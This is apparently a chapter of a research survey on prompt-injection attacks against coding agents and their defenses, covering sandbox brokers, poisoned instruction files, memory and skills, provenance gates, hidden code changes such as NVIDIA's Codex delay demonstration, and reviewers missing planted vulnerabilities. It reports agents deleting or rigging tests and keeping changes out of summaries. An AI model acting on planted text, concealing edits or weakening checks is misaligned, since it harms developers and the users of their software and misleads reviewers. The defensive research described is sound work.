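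The totals make the simpler arrangements look somewhat worse than they are. Eleven attacks targeted signed requests and approvals, which those arrangements don't have, so they were bound to fail. Ten more assumed that the attacker controlled the agent's own program, whereas planted text normally controls only which tools the model calls. Without these 21 attacks, the allowlist and sandbox together failed against 35 of 53, and ZTAC still failed against two.

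The test sandbox also had no protected paths, unlike the sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code. Claude Code protects the editor settings and agent hooks that several of the attacks planted, so it would probably have blocked some of the eight handoffs. The result applies to sandboxes that treat the whole workspace the same way, and doesn't measure the security of either product.

Commey also recreated the mechanisms of ten incidents that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026, including several of Pillar's. The allowlist failed to stop any of them, and the sandbox failed to stop six. ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three, in which the agent wrote an editor task, a hook or part of a repository. These tests used imitations in the test project rather than the affected products.

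### Held requests

Holding a request protects the developer only if the reviewer refuses it. In the experiment nobody answered the 14 held requests, so they did no harm. A reviewer who approved all of them could have let through up to 16 attacks instead of two. When Commey removed the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded, so approval was the most important single defense in the system.

It is unclear whether real reviewers would refuse, even given Anthropic's 93% approval figure. A ZTAC prompt is easier to judge because it shows the real file, but the agent also supplies a reason for its request, which a hijacked agent can make up. Commey did not study how accurate or how tired reviewers would be.

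### What the broker costs

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations and prompted for approval eight times. It failed to start a second program from a script, create a separate copy of Python for the project, and read a file of passwords through Python. The simpler arrangements completed all 46.

Commey also tried seven complete jobs, such as adding a feature, testing it and committing it. ZTAC finished four and failed on three: a build that started other programs, setting up Python, and a Git shortcut that commits every changed file at once. This is the more worrying result, because many ordinary build tools start other programs. If the date library's test runner starts a script, as in the earlier example, ZTAC would block it.

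A developer waiting for a model to respond wouldn't notice the delay ZTAC adds. A request to the broker takes about 4 milliseconds, and the programs in the test took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC.

The evidence comes from one person, who designed the system, chose the attacks and wrote the tests. The tests cover one small project on one Mac and use a scripted client instead of a real agent. A Linux version would need a different design, because Landlock, one of Linux's sandboxing features, can't exclude particular files from a folder it allows. Commey has published the code and results, so others can repeat the tests and add their own attacks.

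Further attacks would probably expose more flaws in ZTAC. Commey found eight while building the tests and reviewing the code. Seven were gaps between a name and the object it refers to, a mistake Commey made repeatedly despite looking for it. For example, one early rule covered the files inside a protected folder but not the folder itself, so a script could prepare a harmful file in another folder and then give that folder the protected name.

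### Files that no rule can protect

ZTAC also depends on a list of rules, which cover only the handoffs Commey knew about. A tool that runs some other file isn't covered until somebody adds a rule for it. Naming the file a tool actually depends on makes each rule harder to avoid, but it doesn't help find tools nobody has thought of.

A list of protected files can't cover every file that later runs outside the sandbox, because the agent has to edit some of them to do its job. Build steps, tests and the program itself all run when the developer next builds or tests the project. In the date library, the agent must be able to change the function and may have good reason to change the test too, so a rule that protected both would prevent the repair.

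Another approach is to restrict the programs that read the files. Cohen and colleagues recommend running editors' helper programs under the same limits as the agent where possible, and limiting the automatic searches that run programs from a project. The developer could also run the date library's tests in a container without access to the home folder or the network. The altered code would still run, but it couldn't read the login keys or contact the attacker. This works only if every program that touches the project runs under such limits, which the developer can't ensure because the library is meant to be used in other people's software.

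## Planted instructions that later sessions load

Running the date library's tests in a container doesn't protect the next agent session, because text can affect an agent without running as code. Planted instructions can reach that session through persistent state, the files an agent keeps between sessions. These include instruction files, skills, and memory files, where the agent saves facts and preferences.

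Suppose the planted passage in the documentation describes a rule that every future release must follow. The agent repairs the function and also adds the rule to the project's instruction file. The session ends and its conversation is gone. A week later the developer starts a new session to publish a release and gives it network access and a publishing key, neither of which the first session had. The harness loads the instruction file before the developer types anything, so the model receives the attacker's rule among the developer's own and could misuse the new access by following it.

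The rule also has more authority in the second session, because it arrives in the file that normally holds the developer's standing instructions rather than in a tool's result, which models are trained to distrust. Nothing in the file shows who wrote which line. The sandbox may not stop the agent from writing the rule there, since Codex's protected paths don't include an instruction file at the top of the project. If the developer commits that file, colleagues' agents will load the rule too.

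### The comparison with stored cross-site scripting

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares this to cross-site scripting, an older attack on websites. The attacker gets a website to deliver the attacker's code to a visitor's browser, which runs it as though it belonged to the site. In the reflected form, the code is in a link and affects only people who follow that link. In the stored form, the attacker puts the code in something the site saves, such as a comment, and the site delivers it to everyone who opens the page.

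Ordinary indirect prompt injection resembles reflected cross-site scripting, because it works while the agent is reading the attacker's page. Text planted in an instruction file is closer to stored cross-site scripting, since later sessions load it. However, the usual fix for stored cross-site scripting doesn't work for instruction files. A website can convert saved comments so that browsers display them without running them, but an instruction file is meant to instruct the model, so converting its contents to harmless data would defeat its purpose.

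### Two chances to fail

The attack has to succeed twice. Let *w* be the chance that the attacker's text gets into persistent state, and *e* the chance that it then leads one later session to do what the attacker wants. If *n* later sessions could act on the text, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does is

*w*(1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*).

With invented values of 5% for *w* and 20% for *e*, the chance is 1% after one later session and 4.9% after 20. It never exceeds *w*, but it approaches *w* if nobody removes the text. As with repeated injections, real results are less independent than this calculation assumes, but a low *e* still gives limited reassurance if a project will have hundreds more sessions.

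### Text that is already in the file

*Bad Memory*, from July 2026, mostly measures *e*. Gadgil and colleagues built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with instruction files, notes about coding and personal finances, and a small programming library. They planted text for one of three goals:

- **Reveal a login key.** A rule in an automatically loaded instruction file required new Python files to contain code that read and printed the user's private key. The rule described this as a license check.
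- **Install a vulnerable package.** A file of notes about preferred tools called for an old version of a package with known security flaws.
- **Recommend a brand.** A file of general behavior rules called for a particular credit card in any answer about money.

The user then asked for something ordinary, either a new search algorithm for the library or advice on everyday spending. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in a single session, with ten trials for each figure.

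| Model | Harness | Reveal a login key | Install a vulnerable package | Recommend a brand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 80% | 100% | 10% | 63.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 0% | 90% | 0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex | 30% | 0% | 40% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 0% | 80% | 100% | 60.0% |

The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never wrote the code that exposed the key, but both usually installed the package. Installing a specific version is a normal part of setting up a project, and Opus noticed the security flaws in only one trial. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it still accepted the instruction as legitimate. In one example, it moved the instruction into the automatically loaded file and told the user to install the package.

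Ten trials without a success are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, so the zeros are weak evidence of immunity. Each goal also had its own file, so differences between the columns could come from either the goal or the file.

Gadgil and colleagues also ran sequences of three sessions, with an unrelated task between two requests that could each set off an attack. When both requests involved the same attack, the login key attack succeeded against Haiku in 60% of first sessions and 100% of third sessions. The researchers think this happened because the first session left the harmful code in a project file, which gave the third session an example to follow. Deleting the planted rule at that point would not have removed that code.

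Opus 4.7 resisted most attacks but seldom removed the planted lines, which remained at the end of 96.7% of the sequences that repeated one attack and 93.3% of those that combined two. In the researchers' example, Opus identified the credit card rule as a probable injection, ignored it, recommended deleting the lines and offered to do so. That is reasonable, since an agent shouldn't rewrite its user's rules unasked. But if the user doesn't reply, the lines remain for the next session, which may use a weaker model because the user has nearly run out of their allowance for the stronger one. GPT-5.2, by contrast, removed the login key rule in all ten sequences that repeated the attack, and in the published example it replaced the rule with one against such code.

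The evidence on *w* is much thinner. The researchers tried to make agents overwrite these files after reading outside content. They report that this did not easily succeed, but give no rates. This result is somewhat surprising, because the workspace's own rules required the agent to save anything useful for future sessions without asking first. However, these were early attempts, and the researchers were mainly interested in the other step.

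### AutoRedClaw's 330 cases

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps in October 2026. It calls getting the text into persistent state "inject" and the text's effect once there "trigger". Each trigger case starts with the text already planted, so the study doesn't follow a single attack from beginning to end.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the cases, including the user's request, the attack, and the files and web pages the agent would need. In one case, the user asks the agent to compare two vendors' proposals. The page for one proposal leads the agent to install an attached skill designed to steal login credentials in later sessions.

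The system then rejected any case without a clear test of success, any where the agent would not come across the attack during its task, and any where the attacker's goal was already met at the start. Finally, it ran each remaining case on a probe system, OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, and kept only the cases where the attack worked. OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer. After 1,500 generated cases, 20.1% of the inject cases and 46.1% of the trigger cases had survived.

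The resulting benchmark has 300 cases, 30 for each combination of step and kind of persistent state, of which there are five. Another 30 cases test ordinary prompt injection, where the harm happens in the same session. Li and colleagues tested Codex and Claude Code on only two of the five kinds, instruction files and skills.

| Test | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
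| Inject, instruction file | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| Inject, skill | 53.3% | 10.0% |
| **Inject, both** | **65.0%** | **26.7%** |
| Trigger, instruction file | 63.3% | 13.3% |
| Trigger, skill | 66.7% | 30.0% |
| **Trigger, both** | **65.0%** | **21.7%** |
| Ordinary prompt injection | 23.3% | 16.7% |

The last row represents seven and five successes out of 30, so the difference between the products in that row means little. Codex wrote attacker text into an instruction file about three times as often as it carried out an ordinary injection. Perhaps saving a note looks less harmful at the time than sending a password somewhere, but this is a guess, since the cases differ in other ways too.

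Some attacks on Claude Code may have failed because the agent got stuck before it reached them, which could partly explain its lower rates. It completed only 36.7% of the user's tasks in the ordinary injection cases, compared with 70.0% for Codex.

### What the filter does to the rates

The benchmark kept only attacks that had worked on OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which raises the attack success rates, most of all for that system. Only 20.1% of the generated cases passed this filter, but 81.3% of the inject cases in the final benchmark succeeded against the same system. The rate is below 100% because a model can respond differently to the same case on a second run, and some cases passed the filter partly by luck.

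For other systems, the effect depends on how much their weaknesses overlap with the probe's. If Codex would have resisted every discarded inject case, its rate across all the generated cases would be 0.201 × 65%, or about 13%. If the discarded cases would have worked on it as often as the others, the rate would be 65%. The true rate is probably between the two. The same calculation for Claude Code gives a range of 5% to 27%. The low ends of these ranges are slightly too low, because some discarded cases were faulty and no system could have failed them.

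Li and colleagues point out that success rates on two older benchmarks are now 1% or less, and argue that their own benchmark is a stronger test. It is more demanding, but the filter guarantees part of the difference in success rates.

This also explains most of the apparent conflict with *Bad Memory*. Gadgil and colleagues tried some attacks on instruction files and found they didn't work easily. Li and colleagues generated attacks in bulk, found that roughly four in five were unusable or failed on their probe, and tested the products on the rest. Both results can be true if most attempts to write into persistent state fail but a long search finds many that succeed. The models also differed, because neither GPT-5.4 nor Sonnet 4.5 was in the earlier study. The studies don't conflict on the effect of text already in place. The averages for the four models in *Bad Memory* run from 23% to 63%,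 and AutoRedClaw's two trigger rates are 22% and 65%.

Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker tests passages before using them. Gadgil and colleagues' figure fits an attacker who writes one passage and uses it untested. An attacker could also install the same agent and keep only the passages that work on it. AutoRedClaw filters passages the same way, so its figure fits that case better, though the attacker would probably choose a better probe.

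### One attack through both steps

Neither study shows whether an agent later follows planted instructions that it has written into its own memory. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, September 2026) tested both whether an agent stored a planted rule and whether it later followed that rule. The user gave the agent a document and asked a question about it. The document contained a rule for the agent to remember, phrased as though the user had written it. In a new session, the user asked for something ordinary, such as a calendar event, and the researchers checked whether the agent also shared private information as the stored rule required.

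In Claude Code, the agent saved the planted rule in 66.9% of trials, and a saved rule worked in a new session 81.7% of the time, which multiplies out to roughly 55% for the whole attack. The figures for OpenClaw were 73.7% and 55.5%, or about 41% overall. However, the researchers ran Claude Code with models from DeepSeek and Qwen instead of Anthropic's own, and the tasks were office work in a simulated environment. The harness did not stop these writes by itself, but the study didn't measure how often Anthropic's Opus would make them.

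Unrelated work did not reliably weaken a stored rule. In Claude Code with one of the DeepSeek models, the calendar attack succeeded 96.7% of the time at first and 93.3% of the time after five harmless interactions. The success rate of an attack involving online forms fell from 86.7% to 50.0%.

Agents can also copy planted text to new places. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) traced a single poisoned tool result through five memory systems, which are programs that extract, link and retrieve notes for an agent, and found all five susceptible. It distinguishes persistence, where a later session retrieves the original entry, from propagation, where later sessions write the attacker's content into new or existing entries. Much the same thing happened in ordinary files when Haiku left the key-reading code in a project file and GPT-5.2 moved the instruction to a more trusted file.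 Anyone cleaning up after an attack therefore has to look for copies, which may be worded differently.

### Skills

An attacker relies less on luck with a skill than with a planted note, because the user or the agent installs a skill in order to follow it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the design. First, a skill's main file consists entirely of instructions, so there is no data to separate them from. Second, a single approval can give a skill lasting permission to read and write files, download code and use the network. The user may give that approval while the skill is still harmless, or after reading only its description.

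Attackers already use this route. The same survey reports that a campaign in February 2026 compromised at least 1,184 skills in a large community marketplace, and that another in July reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted. These attackers published the skills instead of getting an agent to write them, but a skill that an agent installs on an attacker's advice would have the same standing in later sessions.

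### Read-only files and approval

The simplest defense is to make instruction files and skills read-only for the agent, which brings *w* close to zero for those files. This doesn't protect against instructions that arrived with a downloaded project or in rules the user copied from a forum. The restriction also has to cover files that aren't loaded automatically. The package instruction that Opus followed in nine of ten trials was in an ordinary notes file, which the agent read because an instruction file directed it to.

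Read-only files prevent the agent from saving what it learns, which many users want it to do. An agent that discovers how the date library runs its tests can't record it for the next session. The Codex models in *Bad Memory* removed a planted rule, which an agent can't do if the file is read-only.

Gadgil and colleagues recommend a middle course, in which a person explicitly reviews changes to the most influential files. They also suggest tiers, so that notes from less trusted sources can supply facts but can't override safety rules. Review should work better for instruction files than for commands, since the files change rarely and a new line is easy to read. But the approval prompt also needs to show the reviewer where the line came from, because a rule about releases can look sensible even if the agent took it from a documentation page the developer has never opened.

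The harness has to enforce the review. Huang and colleagues added a reminder to the prompt telling the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation. In the calendar attack on Claude Code, the reminder cut the rate at which the agent saved the rule from 83.3% to 6.7% when the rule came from a PDF, but only from 96.7% to 84.4% when it came from plain text. The reminder also told the agent to get confirmation before disclosing information because of a stored rule, but this had no effect, and the stored rule still worked 96.7% of the time.

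Checking memory after it is written has done little to stop attacks so far. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a security-focused variant of OpenClaw that audits its memory and can restore earlier versions. The average success rate of the attacks these features were meant to stop was only about one percentage point lower than in OpenClaw. An audit has to recognize a bad entry, and a well-written one looks like any other note. Some bad entries contain no instructions, such as the plainly worded false statements in *Utility Under Attack* (2026).

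### Provenance gates

Provenance is a record of who or what wrote a piece of content and which sources it came from. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) recommends recording it when the agent writes to memory, so that the system can later give less weight to entries from untrusted sources. However, *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent can hide a web page's origin by summarizing the page in its own words, so that a check on the summary's contents finds nothing wrong.

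Maloyan and Namiot's *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (May 2026) proposes a way to keep the origin of stored text attached to it. In its main example, an email recommends a daily health check and includes a web address. The agent summarizes the email in its memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and it schedules a job that reports to the attacker's address. From then on, the computer's scheduler runs the job without the agent. The owner did ask for a health check, so this is another confused deputy.

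The two researchers gave a model the stored note together with OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content. In 19 of 20 trials, the model still requested a job with the attacker's address. The test was small and used one unnamed model, but the result agrees with the other evidence that warning models is a weak defense.

Their gate is a program outside the model. It labels each piece of text with its source, meaning the channel, the person and the device it came from. Anything the agent produces inherits the sources of everything that went into it. If *S*(*b*) is the set of sources behind item *b*, then something made from items *b*₁ to *b*ₙ has the sources

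*S*(*b*₁) ∪ *S*(*b*₂) ∪ … ∪ *S*(*b*ₙ),

where ∪ combines the sets. A summary of the email therefore keeps the email's label however the agent words it. Before any action with lasting or outside effects, such as running a command, changing the agent's instructions or scheduling a job, the gate checks the combined sources. It allows the action only if the owner trusts all of them or has approved that exact action. The approval works once and comes through a separate device that the model can't write to.

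Ordinary memory writes don't need approval under this scheme. The agent can keep notes on anything it reads, and the labels limit what those notes can later cause. For an agent meant to learn, this is much more suitable than read-only memory.

Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate allows no other actions, given seven assumptions. One is that every relevant read and write passes through the gate's checkpoints, which is hard to achieve in a large program. Their partial implementation covers five of the ten checkpoints and passes 42 tests, but 13 of those only confirm that OpenClaw's source code contains the lines their argument relies on. They have not deployed the gate, and they left measuring attack success and lost usefulness to a later study.

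The loss could be large for a coding agent. The gate treats everything in the model's context as a source of whatever the agent does next. Strangers wrote most of the files in the date library, so once the agent had read one of them, almost every command and edit would need the developer's approval. The developer could declare the project trusted, but then the documentation page with the planted passage would be trusted too. The design suits an assistant that mostly acts on its owner's messages better than it suits an agent whose job is to read other people's code.

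Nobody seems to have measured this drawback. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four memory defenses on ordinary, attack-free conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy, with a margin of error of 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points. One defense reviewed each memory before use. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 withheld memories found a good reason for only two. The provenance check caused no loss, but only because all the text came from the user and the check never had to act.

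For the date library, a simpler arrangement might be enough. The instruction file could be read-only whenever the agent works with unfamiliar material, and the agent could write suggested additions, each with its source, to a separate file that no session loads. The developer would then move the useful ones into the instruction file by hand. They could easily accept a line about how to run the tests, but if a suggested rule covered every future release and came from a page they had never seen, they should at least look at that page first.

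## False results and harmful code that people accept

A suggested rule in a separate file has no effect until the developer accepts it, and much the same is true of the work the developer asked for. People ask agents for code changes, reports and tables of data, then merge the code, act on the report or copy the table into something else. If an attacker has influenced the content, the harm starts when somebody relies on it.

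File rules can't prevent this, because the agent has to write the file the user asked for, and a rule about where it can write doesn't check whether a number in that file is right. NVIDIA's sandbox guidance leaves that check to the user.

### A weakened check in the date library

Suppose the date library's function for listing every day in a period refuses any period longer than 100 years. Without the limit, a visitor to a website that uses the library could use up the server's memory by asking for a billion years. The planted passage in the documentation describes the limit as an old restriction that the project has dropped. The agent fixes the bug that leaves out the last day and removes the limit. One test checks that the function refuses longer periods, so the agent deletes it as out of date.

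All the remaining tests pass. The agent reports that it fixed the function and removed an outdated test, and nothing in its context contradicts this. A colleague reads the report, sees that the tests passed on the build server and merges the change. Websites that update the library lose the limit, and if they let visitors choose the period, an attacker can take them offline with a single request.

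A passing test is good evidence only if a harmful change would have made it fail. In this case the agent could change both the code and the test, so it could make them match. Even tests that the agent can't edit cover only what somebody thought to check. If nobody had written a test for the limit, the agent could have removed the limit without changing any tests.

Attackers can also target tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that included a scenario with a coding agent contributing to an open-source database driver. Text planted in the project's documentation instructed the agent to make a test always pass. An attack scored only if the agent did this and its reply to the user revealed nothing suspicious. A test that always passes does no damage by itself, but nobody will get a warning when the code it covers breaks.

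### NVIDIA's demonstration with Codex

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from April 2026, describes an attack that changed a program and kept the change out of the summary. The company's AI Red Team wrote a small program that printed a greeting, along with a library that simulated a compromised dependency. A developer then asked Codex, running in an isolated environment with internet access turned off, to change the greeting.

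In one case, a library detected during the build that it was running inside Codex and created an instruction file in the project. In an ordinary development environment, it would have done nothing unusual. Codex treated the file as the project's own instructions, added a five-minute delay to the start of the program and didn't mention the delay in its description of the change. The model that summarized the pull request also left it out, because Codex had added a code comment meant for that model.

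Turning off internet access made no difference because the attack didn't need to contact anyone. The harmful library was already in the project, and the result left through the pull request, as it normally would.

Anyone who read the code would have noticed the delay, which was one line in a very short program, just below a comment addressed to AI summarizers. The changed program NVIDIA published also still prints the old greeting, so the agent hadn't done what the developer asked. The attack would have fooled only a reviewer who relied on the summary. That is a weakness, since people use summaries to avoid reading everything, but it is a narrower result than getting a harmful change past careful review.

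NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI asked how much the attack added to the risk already posed by a compromised dependency, and whether reviewers would see the change. In August it concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because a compromised dependency can already run the attacker's code.

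OpenAI is right about what the attacker could do, since the library could have delayed the program without an agent's help. But its reply gives too little weight to where the harm ends up. If developers removed the library, the agent's change would remain in the project's own code. The attacker also didn't need to know anything about that code, because the agent found the right place and wrote a change to fit it.

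The reply also applies only to attackers who can already run code in the project. An attacker who plants a documentation page can't run code there, but in the AutoRedClaw tests Codex often copied an attacker's text into an instruction file. Such an attacker would gain a lot by getting the agent to change the program and hide the change.

Among other measures, NVIDIA recommends pinning each dependency to an exact version, protecting instruction files and setting up alerts for unexpected file changes. Pinning prevents a routine update from bringing in harmful code, but it doesn't help if the pinned version is already compromised.

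### Documents altered inside a chat sandbox

Before coding agents became common, a similar attack worked on office documents. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities* (2025), Sean Park of the security company Trend Micro examined the sandbox that ChatGPT used to analyze files. The sandbox had no internet access, but users could upload Word and Excel files to it and download the edited versions.

Planted instructions got ChatGPT to start, in the sandbox, a background program that replaced the links in the user's documents with a link the attacker had chosen. The sandbox never contacted the attacker. After downloading the document, the user might email it to colleagues, who would open the link from their own computers. A single injection affected every document the user uploaded during the session, which could last for hours.

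Park gives no success rate, so the case shows only that the attack was possible. The attack would be hard to notice, because someone who asked for help with a document's wording has little reason to check where its links lead. But a program could easily check this by comparing the links before and after the edit. Park recommends limiting background programs and checking files as they enter and leave the sandbox.

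### False records that a later session relies on

The person who receives a false result may pass it straight to another agent. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, SkillRelayBench, with 30 pairs of business tasks. In the first session, the agent produces a file or database. In the second, it starts with an empty conversation and uses that file or database.

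The attacker controls two skills, one for each session. The first gets the agent to put something harmful in the file, and the second gets it to act on that content. The researchers tested three kinds of attack. The table gives the average success rate of each and, in the last column, the share of runs in which the harm happened through the file as planned.

| Attack | Example | Success rate | Success through the file |
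|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction propagation | A summary of support records contains a request for an extra upload, and the agent later sends a copy to an unauthorized address | 66.3% | 49.5% |
| Data boundary violation | Private records get mixed in with public ones, and the agent later gives both to a contractor | 59.5% | 40.0% |
| Evidence poisoning | Notes describe an open problem as resolved, and the agent later tells customers that it has been fixed | 68.3% | 61.0% |

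For each kind of attack, the researchers placed the harmful material in the first skill's instructions, its code or its accompanying files. This gave 30 × 3 × 3 = 270 cases. They ran every case once on each of seven models, using Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. The attack success rate ranged from 46.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 77.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The agent completed the user's task in 1,442 of the 1,890 runs, and in 69% of those it also achieved the attacker's goal (53.0% of all runs). A user who checked only that the work was finished would have missed all of these attacks.

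Evidence poisoning was the most successful attack, perhaps because the agent doesn't have to accept a suspicious instruction. The agent does what the user asked but gets a fact wrong, as in tests by Zhang and colleagues where a false claim led to the wrong refund.

These rates are too high for the attack in the date library, where the attacker has only one planted page. In SkillRelayBench, the attacker also has a second skill meant to make the agent use the false content, and the agent has good reason to follow it because the user installed it. Nobody reviewed the tool calls in the benchmark either. The results apply to someone who has installed two skills from the same dishonest publisher, which is plausible given the attacks on skill marketplaces but gives the attacker a much stronger position.

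### Checking an action against the original records

Liao and colleagues also built a defense, SkillRelayGuard, which works in three steps:

1. When a session ends, a separate model works out which skills influenced each file. The system stores this record where the agent can't change it.
2. When a later session reads the file, the system adds the record to the agent's context, with a reminder that nothing in the file can extend what the user has authorized.
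3. Before the agent takes certain actions, such as submitting a report, a separate model compares the proposed action with the user's request and the original materials. It gives the agent its advice and its reasons, but the agent makes the final decision.

Across three combinations of model and harness, the defense reduced the average attack success rate from 69.5% to 10.9%. Agents also completed the user's task in 87.5% of runs, up from 79.6%, probably because correcting a false record often made the result better as well as safer. In one case, a file omitted one of six study participants and falsely stated that no values were missing. With the defense, the agent noticed that its instructions contradicted the file and restored the participant.

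The researchers then turned off parts of the defense on Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Defense | Attack success rate | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 85.6% |
| Provenance record only | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Review only | 25.9% | 95.2% |
| Both | 17.4% | 90.4% |

Telling the agent where a file came from barely helped, while reviewing the action against the original materials helped a lot. That makes sense for false facts. If the notes wrongly mark an open problem as resolved, checking the original list of problems reveals the error, but knowing which skill produced the notes doesn't.

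The fall to 10.9% may overstate the protection. The same model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the agent's actions and later judged whether each attack had succeeded, so if it tended to overlook some kind of harm, it could let an attack through and then fail to count it. The attacks also weren't adapted to the defense, and other defenses have done much worse once attackers adapted. The defense took up about 40% of the running time, or a minute and a half per case.

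It also needs reliable original materials. In the date library, the planted page was part of the project before the agent started, so a reviewing model might treat it as an original record and conclude that the removal of the limit was well supported.

### How often people notice

Several studies have tested whether programmers notice harmful code from an AI assistant. In 2023, Oh, Lee and colleagues gave three programming tasks to 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts (*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*). Some used a ChatGPT-like tool that suggested insecure code, and they accepted the bad suggestions 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the task.

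In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) got similar results with an attacker who had tampered with the participant's ChatGPT account or web browser. In the account experiment, seven of eight participants submitted code with the planted vulnerabilities, and in the browser experiment, 10 of 13 missed them. Most participants were graduate students with formal security training. One of the few who submitted clean code had noticed something odd but thought it was text left over from the previous participant.

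That study was small and used an older model. Participants in both studies copied code from an assistant instead of reviewing an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the one in the date library. They gave each of 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent that edited the code directly. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions explained that those checks covered only basic functions.

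Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

They had usually tried to check the code, as the next table shows. Each row counts the tasks in which the participant reached at least that step.

| Step | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
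| Checked a specific risk in the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced a result that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from reading and editing the code without a targeted test. The biggest loss was between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when calculating a member's bill. Rerunning the example didn't reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

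Participants who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after they had seen their first-half results. But alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visibly failed task, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group was very small, so this is only suggestive.

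It's hard to say whether developers at work would do better or worse. Some participants put in less effort because the tasks didn't matter to them, and a developer might take more care with a real product. But a third of the tasks had a hidden defect, while a developer may review hundreds of legitimate changes before seeing an attack. Dissanayake and colleagues also chose defects of varying difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, and an attacker would prefer the difficult ones.

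The earlier expected-loss example assumed a 0.2 chance that a reviewer accepts a harmful change. This study's figure of about 0.6 would raise the expected loss from $100 to $140 per job.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers have improved a lot. Amro and Alalfi (2025) found in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* that Copilot's review feature often missed serious vulnerabilities and mostly commented on minor issues such as coding style. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant 1,088 working vulnerabilities in copies of 14 open-source libraries, then asked three AI reviewers to find and repair them. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85%, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. An attack counted as caught only if it no longer worked on the reviewed code.

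The table shows how often attacks survived the review.

| What the reviewer received | Attacks | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change for an assigned task | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| One change by an attacker who had seen the project's real fix | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| A history of 50 to 199 changes | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |

The long histories and the single changes contained different attacks, so length alone may not explain the difference. To test this, the researchers gave Sonnet 5 the same 143 attacks twice. It caught 80% with the full history and 90% with only the relevant changes.

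Reviewers ran the project's own tests more often in reviews that missed an attack than in reviews that caught one. They wrote new test inputs much more often in the successful reviews. This doesn't prove that the new tests caused the success, since a reviewer that already suspects some code is more likely to test it. In over a third of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed in long histories, it had never opened any of the planted lines.

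In 79% of GPT-6-Sol's misses, it rejected the change but then repaired the wrong code. If a project refused to merge anything the reviewer had rejected, only about 2% of all the attacks would have gotten past GPT-6-Sol. However, Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes, and a reviewer that rejected everything would stop every attack.

False alarms could be a serious problem. In an experiment in *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 96% of files with a known vulnerability, but also 88% of files in which developers had already fixed it. Some of the fixed files may have had other flaws, but developers who get a warning about nearly every file will soon stop reading the warnings.

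An attacker can also influence an AI reviewer through the text submitted with a change. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that crude attempts failed or backfired, but carefully refined ones got 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities past the review. Removing the submitter's text before the review restored detection in every affected case. This defense takes little effort and would have kept Codex's misleading description away from a reviewer in NVIDIA's demonstration, but it would not have removed the comment in the code or a planted page elsewhere in the project. A reviewer that opened the date library's documentation to see whether the limit was obsolete would read the same false statement as the agent that removed the limit.

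A hijacked agent is a poor reviewer of its own work because the planted passage is still in its context when the developer asks it to check the change. A new session with the same model is better. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models that were shown vulnerable code they had written earlier flagged 70 of 89 cases. However, they still missed about one in five, and those flaws were accidental rather than caused by an injection.

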